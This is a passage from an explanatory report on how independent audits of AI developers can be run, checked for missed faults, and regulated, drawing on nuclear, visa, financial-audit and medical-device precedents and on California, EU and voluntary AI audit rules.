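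Inspecting at short notice transfers well to checking an AI developer's records, because the auditor can keep the choice of releases secret until arrival and then watch an employee retrieve the logs. It works badly for repeating a hacking test, which may take days to set up.

AI audits can also adopt the practice of working in pairs. One auditor asks questions and the other writes down the answers, and each records a conclusion before they discuss it. A second person makes it harder for a confident engineer to talk an auditor out of a finding. Unless the two have different backgrounds, though, they will miss the same things, like the two graduates of the same course discussed earlier.

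An auditor can take an independent measurement by computing a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone changes the file. If the hash of the released model matches the one in the test record, the safety team tested that version. A lightly trained auditor can run the hashing program, but may need an engineer to confirm that the file is the one used to serve customers.

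A hash can also reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does. The seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows inspectors later if someone has. An auditor who takes a hash of the approval log in March can tell in June whether anyone has changed the March entries, though not whether those entries were true in March. Hashes are less useful for models than for logs, because a developer can copy a model, unlike plutonium, and run the copy elsewhere.

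The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power site. They have free access to the plant and see its daily operations, while specialists visit for particular inspections. The commission generally moves residents after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the plant's staff.

Resident inspectors did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The inspectors had known about several symptoms, such as filters that kept clogging, but had not recognised what they meant together. Despite their access and long training, they still needed someone to ask why the same minor repair kept recurring. An AI developer could host a resident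 general auditor who attends release meetings and reads incident reports, but that auditor would need a rule for when to refer a repeated small problem to a specialist.

### A working procedure for an AI audit

Suppose a developer has made twelve releases and has 1,000 records of staff getting access to model files. The audit team has a lead auditor, four general auditors, an evaluations specialist, and an on-call engineer. The lead and the specialist write the checks before the visit, and the general auditors test them on a few files.

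1. A program compares dates, versions and names in all the records. The engineer confirms that the records are complete.
2. General auditors work in pairs. They open the evidence themselves, ask agreed questions, and note what they saw and where.
3. For each check, the pair records "confirmed", "contradicted", "unconfirmed" or "referred". They may write "confirmed" only about something they have seen.
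4. If a written trigger applies, the pair must refer the item. Only the person who receives the referral can close it, with a written reason.
5. The specialist repeats the hacking test for one or two releases, and makes any adequacy judgements the contract requires.
6. Someone who has not seen the pair's conclusion reviews a random share of the clean findings.
7. The lead writes the report, which lists disagreements the team could not settle and referrals nobody has answered.

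How much work referrals create depends on how well the team writes the triggers. A good trigger describes something anyone can see. "Refer anything suspicious" is a poor one, because people with limited training often don't know what should make them suspicious.

| What the auditor sees | Who receives the referral |
|---|---|
| The settings in the test record differ from those of the released product | Evaluation specialist |
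| The system log shows more test runs than the file does | Evaluation specialist and lead |
| A safeguard has failed, or needed the same repair, three times | Engineer |
| An employee explains a gap but has no record to support the explanation | Lead |
| An employee says they are afraid to answer | Lead, on the same day |
| The pair still does not understand an entry after ten minutes | Engineer or specialist |

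The first trigger would catch the hacking test that was run with the model's software tools switched off, because a general auditor only has to notice that two lists of settings differ. The specialist writes the trigger once, and general auditors can then apply it to every file. A trigger can only catch faults the specialist thought of, so the specialist should also read a few complete files in which no trigger applied.

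The commissioner needs to budget for the referrals. If triggers apply to 30 items and each takes a specialist three hours, that is 90 hours, or a little over two weeks of full-time work. Most referrals may be harmless. In the 2010 visa figures, fraud units confirmed only 22% of referrals, but the others were still worth checking. If almost every referral turns out to be a real fault, the triggers are probably too narrow.

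#### How many clean findings to review

The consular minimum of 10% is a reasonable starting point for a large set of records. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 access records are faulty and the general auditors recognise 30% of them. They find 15 and mark the other 35 as clean, along with the 950 sound records. A specialist who recognises 90% of faults then rereads a random tenth of the 985 records marked clean.

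On average, the specialist will find only about three of the 35 missed faults, but the chance of finding at least one is about 96%, so the review is very likely to show that the auditors are missing faults. If the specialist finds one, the team should look for the same kind of fault in all the records. If the specialist finds two or more of different kinds, someone better trained should reread the whole set. Unless the procedure requires these steps, the lead may correct only the faults the specialist found and leave the rest.

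Ten per cent is far too little for the twelve releases, since only one would be reviewed. The specialist should review all twelve, which would still take less time than the access records. New auditors also need more review at first, as new visa officers do. A commissioner could start by having half of each auditor's clean findings reviewed and reduce the share as the reviewer finds fewer mistakes, but never below a tenth.

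The State Department had the consular officer's own supervisor do the review, which makes the review useful for teaching. An audit should instead use a reviewer from outside the team. A supervisor in an audit firm may also be responsible for finishing on time and keeping the client happy, so an outside reviewer has less reason to overlook a mistake. Contradicted findings need review as well, and the developer will usually insist on it.

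#### Learning from what happens later

Visa officers can learn from validation studies because overstaying is fairly common and the government records who leaves. Severe AI failures are too rare for auditors to learn this way. Suppose auditors examine the same ten developers every year, and each developer has a 1% chance of a severe failure in a given year. The chance that none of them has one in five years is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so even auditors who never found a problem would probably see no severe failures among the developers they passed.

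An audit firm can track smaller and more frequent outcomes instead. Six months after an audit, it could check 50 findings marked "confirmed" to see whether each safeguard has failed since, whether the developer has corrected the record, and whether staff have found a way round the rule. The contract needs to provide for this return visit, because the developer has little reason to allow it afterwards.

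A failure in the results does not always mean the auditor made a mistake, because a safeguard that worked in March may have broken by May. The firm should therefore check whether the original evidence for each failure already showed the fault. If it did, the specialist can turn it into a new trigger. The State Department similarly asked embassies to include their studies in twice-yearly fraud reports, which it used to update its guidance. Such guidance needs updating because dishonest applicants adapt. Only four countries were in the top ten for visa fraud in both 2005 and 2010, and a list of triggers for AI audits could go out of date much faster.

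## Re-examining finished audits

An audit firm can't calculate its detection rate from its own reports, because they don't record the problems its auditors missed, and nobody has a reason to reopen a clean report. Seeded-fault tests give an estimate, but auditors taking a test don't face a developer who hides records or a client who may not rehire the firm. Someone has to repeat part of the finished work to measure the detection rate in real audits.

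### How to repeat an audit

The back-checks in Gujarat did this for pollution readings, which a second team could simply take again. An AI audit needs more preparation:

1. After the auditors sign their reports, an outside body draws some audits at random, including clean ones.
2. A stronger team gets the same claims and criteria, but not the first team's conclusions. It has more time, and it may ask for evidence the first team never requested.
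3. Where the teams disagree, someone from neither team decides who was right, without knowing which team reached which conclusion.
4. The outside body publishes how many problems the first teams missed and how many of their findings were false alarms, with a margin of error for each.

The outside body has to re-examine clean audits too, because they may have missed problems, just as visa supervisors have to review approvals as well as refusals. A second team that knew the first team's conclusions would tend to look for reasons to agree with them.

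The evidence also has to be preserved as it was at the time of the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. If the first team missed a fault and the developer has since repaired it, the second team will not find it, and the first team's mistake will go undetected. The contract should therefore require the developer to keep the audited version of the model, along with the logs and test records from that date.

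There are too few frontier developers to draw a useful sample of whole audits. The outside body can instead sample individual conclusions, since ten audits may contain several hundred. This is also much cheaper than redoing an audit that cost $300,000 or more. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent checks of audit quality and publish the results.

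### An example with its margin of error

Suppose ten finished audits contain 600 conclusions, of which 540 are clean and 60 report a problem. A stronger team redoes 100 of the clean conclusions and 30 of the reported problems, chosen at random. It finds a missed problem in 8 of the 100 clean conclusions and decides that 6 of the 30 reported problems were false alarms.

If the rest are similar, the first auditors missed about 43 problems (8% of 540) and correctly reported 48 (80% of 60). They therefore found about 53% of the problems (48 of 91). About one in five of the problems they reported did not exist.

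The margin of error is wide. With 8 misses in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share of clean conclusions that hide a problem runs from about 3.5% to 15%. That means between 19 and 82 missed problems and a detection rate between 37% and 72%, before allowing for uncertainty about the false alarms. Halving the margin would take roughly four times as many repeated conclusions. This sample is large enough to show that the auditors miss a lot, but too small to show whether they have improved slightly since last year.

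The stronger team will miss some faults too. Comparing what two teams find in the same files gives a rough estimate of how many, by a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the first team finds 20 real faults and the second, without seeing the first team's results, finds 30, of which 15 are the same. The first team caught 15 of the second team's 30, or 50%, and the second caught 15 of the first team's 20, or 75%. The estimated total is 20 × 30 / 15, or 40 faults, so both teams missed about five. If both teams overlook the same subtle faults, the real total is higher.

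### New York City's law on hiring tools

The closest AI case comes from New York City, where employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and must post a summary online. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of this law, calls it the first in the world to require such audits of commercial products. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement.

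City staff reviewed 32 companies' posted bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same group and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, city staff had caught about 6% of them. If only half were real, they had caught about 12%. The Comptroller's auditors were looking for weaknesses in the department's work, so they may have been quicker to call something a potential violation. Even so, nearly all of the 17 would have to be false alarms for the city's review to have been thorough.

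*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department acknowledged its limited technical capability. The department had arranged for the city's technology office to help, but did not consistently ask for that help when deciding whether the law covered a tool. DLA Piper adds that city staff did not use the department's own enforcement workbook. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap came from a lack of expertise and how much from not using the workbook. Both problems were fairly easy to fix, since the specialists and the workbook already existed.

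The Comptroller's auditors also tested how the city handled complaints by calling its public hotline with questions about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of these calls, so they never reached the department. The department had received very few complaints, which without the test calls could easily have suggested that most employers were obeying the law. The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

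Re-examining posted audits won't reveal employers that wrongly decided the law didn't cover their tools and so posted nothing. *Null Compliance* draws a similar lesson about how much discretion lawmakers should leave to the companies they regulate. A body that re-examines AI audits should also check which developers, models or claims were never audited.

### How US regulators inspect financial auditors

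After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a permanent body that inspects the financial auditors of companies listed in the United States. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and those with fewer than 100 listed clients at least once every three years.

For the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors reviewed parts of 64 Deloitte audits. They chose 48 because of their risks and 12 at random, and a team that follows emerging topics chose the other four. In three audits, the inspectors found that Deloitte had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, which the PCAOB calls a Part I.A deficiency. In one of the three, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices behind some of its client's revenue, and one of its samples was too small.

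The inspectors review the auditor's file rather than repeat the audit. They see what the auditor kept and what the company published, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. If the company hid a contract from its auditor, the inspectors probably won't find it either.

The four largest firms (the Big Four) had a combined deficiency rate of 8% in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two firms. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% for 2024, down from 46% for 2023, and Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) reports further improvement at a broad range of firms in 2025. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms separately, and found faults in 66% of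 those it selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

#### Why the rates are hard to interpret

These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary audit falls short, because inspectors mostly pick audits they expect to be difficult. All three deficient Deloitte audits came from the risk-based selection. A deficiency also means the auditor did too little work, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. The inspectors did not classify any of the three as having an incorrect opinion. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the audit industry, makes the same point.

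The rates may also understate the problem, since inspectors read only part of each file and can't check it against the company's books. The 12 audits selected at random at Deloitte avoid the bias towards difficult audits, and none had a Part I.A deficiency. But if 22% of all Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would include no deficient audits about one time in 20. Inspectors would need about 59 random audits to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deficiency if the true rate were 5%.

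It is also unclear what the fall from 20% to 8% means. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance of such a fall from random variation. It suggests that the regulator may have grown laxer, but describes this as speculation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's budget by nearly 10%, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

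Results from other years and other regulators give the sceptics only mild support, because regulators inspect different audits in different ways. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, so 8% would be good but not unheard of. Canada's regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025, barely lower than in 2024 but well below the 34% in 2023. A global survey of regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

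The deficiency rate could have fallen because fewer audits were deficient or because inspectors recognised fewer of the deficiencies. The PCAOB could find out which by having its current inspectors review a random sample of files from 2023 without seeing the earlier results. If they reported far fewer deficiencies than their predecessors, the inspections had become more lenient. A body that checks AI auditors should keep a set of old files from the start and have its inspectors review them again every year or two.

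#### The board's plans in 2026

Demetrios Logothetis, who became PCAOB chairman in February 2026 after more than four decades in the audit profession, objects that inspectors draw conclusions about a whole firm from a "non-statistical sample" of its audits. He wants them to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and checks its staff (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). Inspectors would still review individual audits, but they would change how many they review and how they choose them. A new standard for quality control systems takes effect on 15 December, after final approval by the SEC (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

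Inspecting an audit firm's system makes sense if one weak procedure causes the same fault in hundreds of audits. Logothetis cites Marcum, an audit firm that regulators accused of growing faster than it could supervise its work, which is a likely danger for new AI audit firms too. But an inspector who confirms that a firm runs training courses and reviews its files has done a conformity check, which the firm could pass while still missing half the problems in the work it audits. An AI regime that copies the PCAOB's new approach should therefore also keep repeating a random sample of audits, since only repeating them can measure the detection rate.

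### The PIP breast implants

Repeating an audit exactly can reproduce the first team's mistake. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection body, had certified PIP's quality system. By the time French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

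The facts came out in several investigations and court cases. The EU's Court of Justice recorded in a 2017 judgment that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder told police that staff hid the evidence before the visits.

A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. That seems right, because an ordinary bookkeeper could have checked whether PIP bought enough approved gel for the number of implants it made. Even if PIP had forged its invoices, a laboratory could have caught the fraud by testing implants from a hospital's stock.

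A second team of highly qualified auditors, sent on an announced visit to examine the same quality documents, would probably have issued another clean report. Anyone comparing the two reports would then have greatly overestimated the first team's detection rate. The stronger team in an AI audit must therefore be free to look outside the original procedure. It could compare the developer's bills for computing time with its list of training and test runs, which might expose a run missing from the list. It could also test the model through an ordinary customer account, in case the developer had given auditors a safer version.

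### Consequences for bad auditors

Publishing auditors' detection rates changes little if auditors with poor rates face no consequences. The inspection formula from earlier shows how often someone must re-examine audits to deter corner-cutting. Suppose an audit firm can save $50,000 by skipping some of the work, and a second team would notice this 90% of the time. If an outside body re-examines one audit in ten, the firm has a 9% chance of getting caught. The penalty must then exceed about $506,000, slightly more than the $500,000 fee in the earlier example, to make skipping the work unprofitable on average. If the body re-examined half of all audits, the penalty would only need to exceed about $61,000.

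If an auditor doesn't recognise a weak hacking test, it is better to retrain them or give them different work than to fine them, because a fine won't help them recognise one.

Legal liability can bring large penalties, but slowly. A court of appeal in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, eleven years after the PIP fraud came to light. Victims also have to show that the certifier did less than the law required. In 2017, the Court of Justice held that EU law did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. A contract for an AI audit should therefore state which records the auditor must examine, so that everyone can later check whether the auditor did.

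Losing accreditation hurts a firm more directly, because the firm can no longer sell audits. In November 2026 the PCAOB notified 97 firms that it was about to withdraw their registrations, the largest such group in its history. The notices appear to rest on a rule that, CFO Dive reports, covers firms that don't file annual reports or pay their fees. The PCAOB has thus found it much easier to remove large numbers of inactive firms than firms that audit badly.

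The number of disciplinary cases the board completes also depends on who is in charge. In 2025 it completed 28 cases over auditing failures before its previous chair left in July, and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues First Enforcement Order Since January* describes a 2026 case against a Hong Kong firm that had not obtained a required second review for any of six audits. Proving that an auditor judged a safeguard badly would be much harder than proving that a review is missing, so a regime that relies on punishment will mostly punish conformity failures.

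Publication costs less than a disciplinary case, and regulators can use it as a threat. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them by then. The PCAOB (2026) added such criticisms to two earlier reports on 1 September. Canada began publishing inspection reports on individual firms in March 2026. But publication works only if clients read the reports. Logothetis said he had heard that audit committees, which oversee companies' auditors, "have tuned out the PCAOB", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB Chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board’s credibility problem*.

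Small samples can also make a published ranking unfair. Suppose a second team redoes 20 clean conclusions from each of two AI audit firms and finds one miss at the first and three at the second. The second firm's miss rate looks three times as high, but the difference could easily be luck, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.1% to 25% for the first firm and 3% to 38% for the second. The publisher should include the intervals and combine several years' results before ranking firms.

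### When auditors write to protect themselves

Auditors who expect someone to reopen their work may write reports that protect them from blame instead of informing the reader. They could report trivial faults, fill the conclusion with caveats, or confirm only what is beyond dispute. Auditors with limited training may be especially prone to this, because they are less sure which faults matter. Strict penalties could also drive careful people out of a field that already has too few of them.

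The evidence for this worry is mostly anecdotal. Two lawyers who advise company boards write in National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* that the prospect of a PCAOB inspection explains many of the forms, document requests and extra caution that directors complain about. Some of that caution may be what the inspections are meant to produce. An auditor who asks for the log of all test runs because an inspector might later ask for it has still done a better audit.

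The outside body can remove much of the temptation by the way it scores audits. Like the examiner in a seeded-fault test, it must count false alarms as well as missed problems. Even then, an auditor who marked every claim "unconfirmed" would have a perfect record on both counts. The second team should therefore also record it as a mistake when the first team had enough evidence to reach a conclusion and did not, for example when the developer handed over a signed approval for the right version and the auditor still wrote "unconfirmed".

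Penalties should depend on what the auditor did with the evidence available. An auditor who followed the procedure and missed a well-hidden fault should explain what happened and help improve the checks, but should not be fined. One who falsely claimed to have opened a record should lose the right to audit. For failures between these two, the body can require training or closer supervision and then repeat more of that auditor's work the following year. A junior auditor who expects this treatment has less reason to hide a mistake, so the people who write the checks will learn about it sooner.

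## What laws and standards require of an auditor

A law can require auditors to register, disclose conflicts of interest, follow a procedure, or prove that they can find problems. As of December 2026, AI laws and standards often require the first three but rarely the fourth. Several require competent staff, but none of those in the table below requires auditors to find planted faults before they start work, as the nuclear industry does with its ultrasonic inspectors.

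### Who has to undergo an audit

Competence rules matter most where an audit is compulsory, because a developer with a legal deadline will hire whoever is available. Few laws require one. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but does not require them to let an outsider check their compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and does not require audits either. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large developers from 2028. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

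In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state designates as having expertise in assessing AI risks. California is the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but SB 813 gives developers one reason to. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", in the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer might buy an audit mainly to help defend itself in court. It would then have little reason to pay for a thorough audit if courts gave a shallow one as much weight.

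The table compares these two laws with California's later proposals, two voluntary commitments by developers, and the international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems.

| Instrument and status | Competence | Independence | Access | Reporting | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, California (law; registration compulsory from 2029) | The team must have the necessary skills between them; no test | No interest likely to impair objectivity; 12-month bar on some former employees | No right of access | Report to the developer, including gaps in the evidence | The state may investigate complaints and remove an auditor |
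| SB 813, California (law; criteria due in May 2027) | The state must consider whether staff have enough technical expertise | No payment that depends on results; no control by the developer | No right of access | Yearly report on methods and funding to the state | The state can suspend or end a designation |
| California's November 2026 proposals (not law) | Licence, which the state could revoke for weak expertise | The state might assign auditors to developers | Sufficient access to models | Unredacted findings to regulators | State licensing |
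| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (voluntary) | Expertise in the risk and experience of testing models | Evaluators must be independent of the developer | Adequate access, information and time | Developer passes available reports to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office supervises the developer, not the evaluator |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nothing specified | "Independent", without a definition | Nothing specified | Reports to a committee of the developer's board | None |
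| ISO/IEC 42006 (voluntary standard) | Certifier must define and assess its auditors' competence | Certifier may not certify its own consulting work | Client opens the records and staff within the agreed scope | Report to the client, plus a certificate | Accreditation bodies check certifiers |

### California's register of auditors

The AB 1405 register covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Checking whether a large developer followed its own release rule probably counts, if the rule is part of the framework that SB 53 requires the developer to follow. Testing how well a model can hack may not count, so an unregistered firm could keep selling that service after 2029.

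To register, an auditor must give its business details, any certificates it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must explain the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a detection rate, but it applies only to auditors who make such claims. A firm whose staff found only six of 20 planted faults in a test could therefore register without disclosing the result, as long as it made no such claims.

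The state will publish what auditors submit, except trade secrets, so anyone commissioning an audit can see which firms offer evidence about their methods and ask the others for it. The state must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, so a firm cannot accurately advertise its registration number as proof of quality.

AB 1405 requires the people assigned to an audit to collectively have the knowledge, skills and abilities to perform it, including any specialised expertise. This usefully allows a team of general auditors with one or two specialists. But the firm decides whether its own team is good enough, and the state would normally review that decision only after a complaint. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the register of auditors, may adopt further professional standards on competence, so it could require a test of whether auditors can find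 deliberately planted faults without a new law being passed.

#### The 12-month rule

An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. For example, an engineer who ran the developer's hacking tests until March could not audit those tests until the following March, but could immediately audit a part of the company they had nothing to do with.

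An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law only forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept one during the audit, so an auditor can give a developer a favorable report and apply for a job there days later. California kept a different cooling-off rule, which excludes more people from the field than the dropped one would have. Mondaq calls the law's independence standards rigorous, which seems right for the audit itself but not for what happens afterwards. Whoever commissions an audit can add the 12-month ban to the contract.

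The law also prohibits an auditor from having any financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such a relationship. The agency would have to decide whether a consultancy that sells a developer's models to its own clients can audit that developer.

#### Accountants, reports and complaints

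Licensed accountants and their firms can instead satisfy the law's rules on independence and competence by complying with their profession's own standards, and they have similar latitude over what a report contains. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The profession's standards require competence, and it has a long history of disciplining members, but an accountancy board has much more experience with incomplete files than with badly designed hacking tests.

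The law's reporting rules are better than its competence rules. The auditor must list anything within the scope of the audit that they did not assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. If a developer refuses to hand over the log of its test runs, the auditor must report that, but the law gives auditors no power to obtain the log. The report goes to the developer, which need not publish it, so a hospital that wants to read about the gaps will have to make access to the report a condition of buying the model.

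Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, so a second team could re-examine the work, but nobody has a duty to. The agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, and the law protects an audit firm's employees who report one. Such reports may expose a firm that invents evidence, because an employee could know about it. They are unlikely to expose honest auditors who miss faults, since neither the auditors nor a satisfied developer will complain.

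### Verification organisations and the governor's order

SB 813 could do more than AB 1405 to test competence, depending on criteria that the state has not yet written. An applicant for IVO status must submit qualifications demonstrating its competence, along with the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has staff with sufficient technical expertise. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, says the law will ensure that IVOs have appropriate expertise and use credible methods. That will be true if the agency asks applicants to show what they can find. If it accepts degrees and past job titles instead, an IVO could resemble the pollution auditors of Gujarat, who also had those credentials.

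The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' advice is useful because they know where faults are easily missed, but they work for the companies that IVOs will assess and may prefer criteria that their employers can easily meet. The agency can reduce this risk by using their suggestions for the kinds of fault to include in a test without showing them the test itself.

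Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding, its governance, or the information in its application. It doesn't have to report how many faults it found, how many of its findings turned out to be wrong, or what a second team found when it repeated the work. The legislature therefore may not be able to tell from these reports which IVO is the most reliable, even after several years.

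On 18 September, nine days after he signed both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Auditing without registration becomes illegal only in 2029, so for about a year anyone commissioning an audit may find both registered and unregistered firms available.

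The order also asked for advice on stronger laws, which the agency delivered on 16 November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Under its proposals, licensed IVOs would turn state safety standards into test procedures, assess large developers continuously, get sufficient access to their models, and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

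CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked expertise or independence, and might assign evaluations itself so that developers no longer choose their auditors. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous described "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Assignment by the state would remove much of that pressure. Another proposal would fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The surcharge would make thorough audits slightly more expensive, which works against the aim of encouraging them.

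These proposals would fill most of the gaps in the two September laws, but none had become law by early December. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature was due back on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

California is also writing rules for audits of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, and in some respects these are stricter than its AI laws. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* describes draft regulations that would require an audit team to have "demonstrated competence" in the relevant data systems. Its findings could not rely primarily on managers' attestations or on the mere existence of policies. An executive would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the auditors had access to information and that nobody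 tried to influence them. Checking whether a broker deleted someone's record is easier than checking a hacking test, but all of these rules would work equally well in an AI audit, and a commissioner could copy them into a contract now.

### Voluntary commitments

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page document signed by President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board that oversees the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

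The accord contains no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. A developer could pick an auditor with limited training, give them a week, keep the report private, and still do what the accord describes. No authority can penalise a company that does less.

The board committee is potentially the most useful part, because its members can demand more than the accord requires. They could choose the auditor themselves, ask for a score on seeded faults, and read the full report before management edits it. Directors who don't do this will have trouble telling whether an audit was thorough.

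The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific about who may test a model. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, as well as testing them internally. The evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, plus technical skill and experience in evaluating models. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. These terms would exclude most people with limited training from leading an evaluation, and they barely cover the records and approvals that such people could check.

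A developer may skip external evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, a model that has already been through the process. It may also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

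The second exception is reasonable because the field has so few experts that a strict rule would let a handful of evaluators block any release. But the developer decides who is qualified and how much extra uncertainty there is, and it gains time if the search fails. The AI Office, which supervises these developers for the European Commission, should therefore ask to see the call for evaluators, the applications, and the reason for each rejection, to check whether the developer turned down qualified evaluators.

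Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself in certain circumstances, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. California has no equivalent power. The Commission could repeat an external evaluation to see whether the first evaluator missed anything, which would be better evidence of that evaluator's competence than the qualifications in the Code.

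### What a management-system certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and routines through which a company manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. A certifier must define the competence its auditors need and assess whether they have it. It may use exams or watch auditors work, but it may also use interviews and training records. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers in turn, and their assessors accompany some audits. These assessors will notice a careless interview, but a fault the auditor misses will go undetected if the assessor can't recognise it either.

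A certificate shows that, in the records the auditors sampled, the company had assigned responsibility for AI, assessed risks, audited itself and corrected the faults it found. For the release rule, a certification auditor would check whether the company had identified hacking as a risk, chosen a test to control it, and run the test as planned. The standard does not set how difficult the test must be or how much hacking ability is too much, so a company that runs a weak test before every release can qualify. Disorganized records may prevent certification even if the test is excellent.

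Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The following year, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey could not support its claim about automated research. The certificate and the finding are compatible because a certification auditor doesn't have to decide whether a particular argument about risk is sound. The certificate has some value as evidence that Anthropic has a process for making and reviewing such arguments. METR examined one of the arguments that process produced.

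Anyone shown a certificate should read its scope first, because it may cover a single product or division and leave out the team that trains new models. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check each year, and a frontier developer may release several models between checks. Auditors will often have looked at nothing since a particular model's release, so a buyer who cares about that model should ask what they have examined since then.

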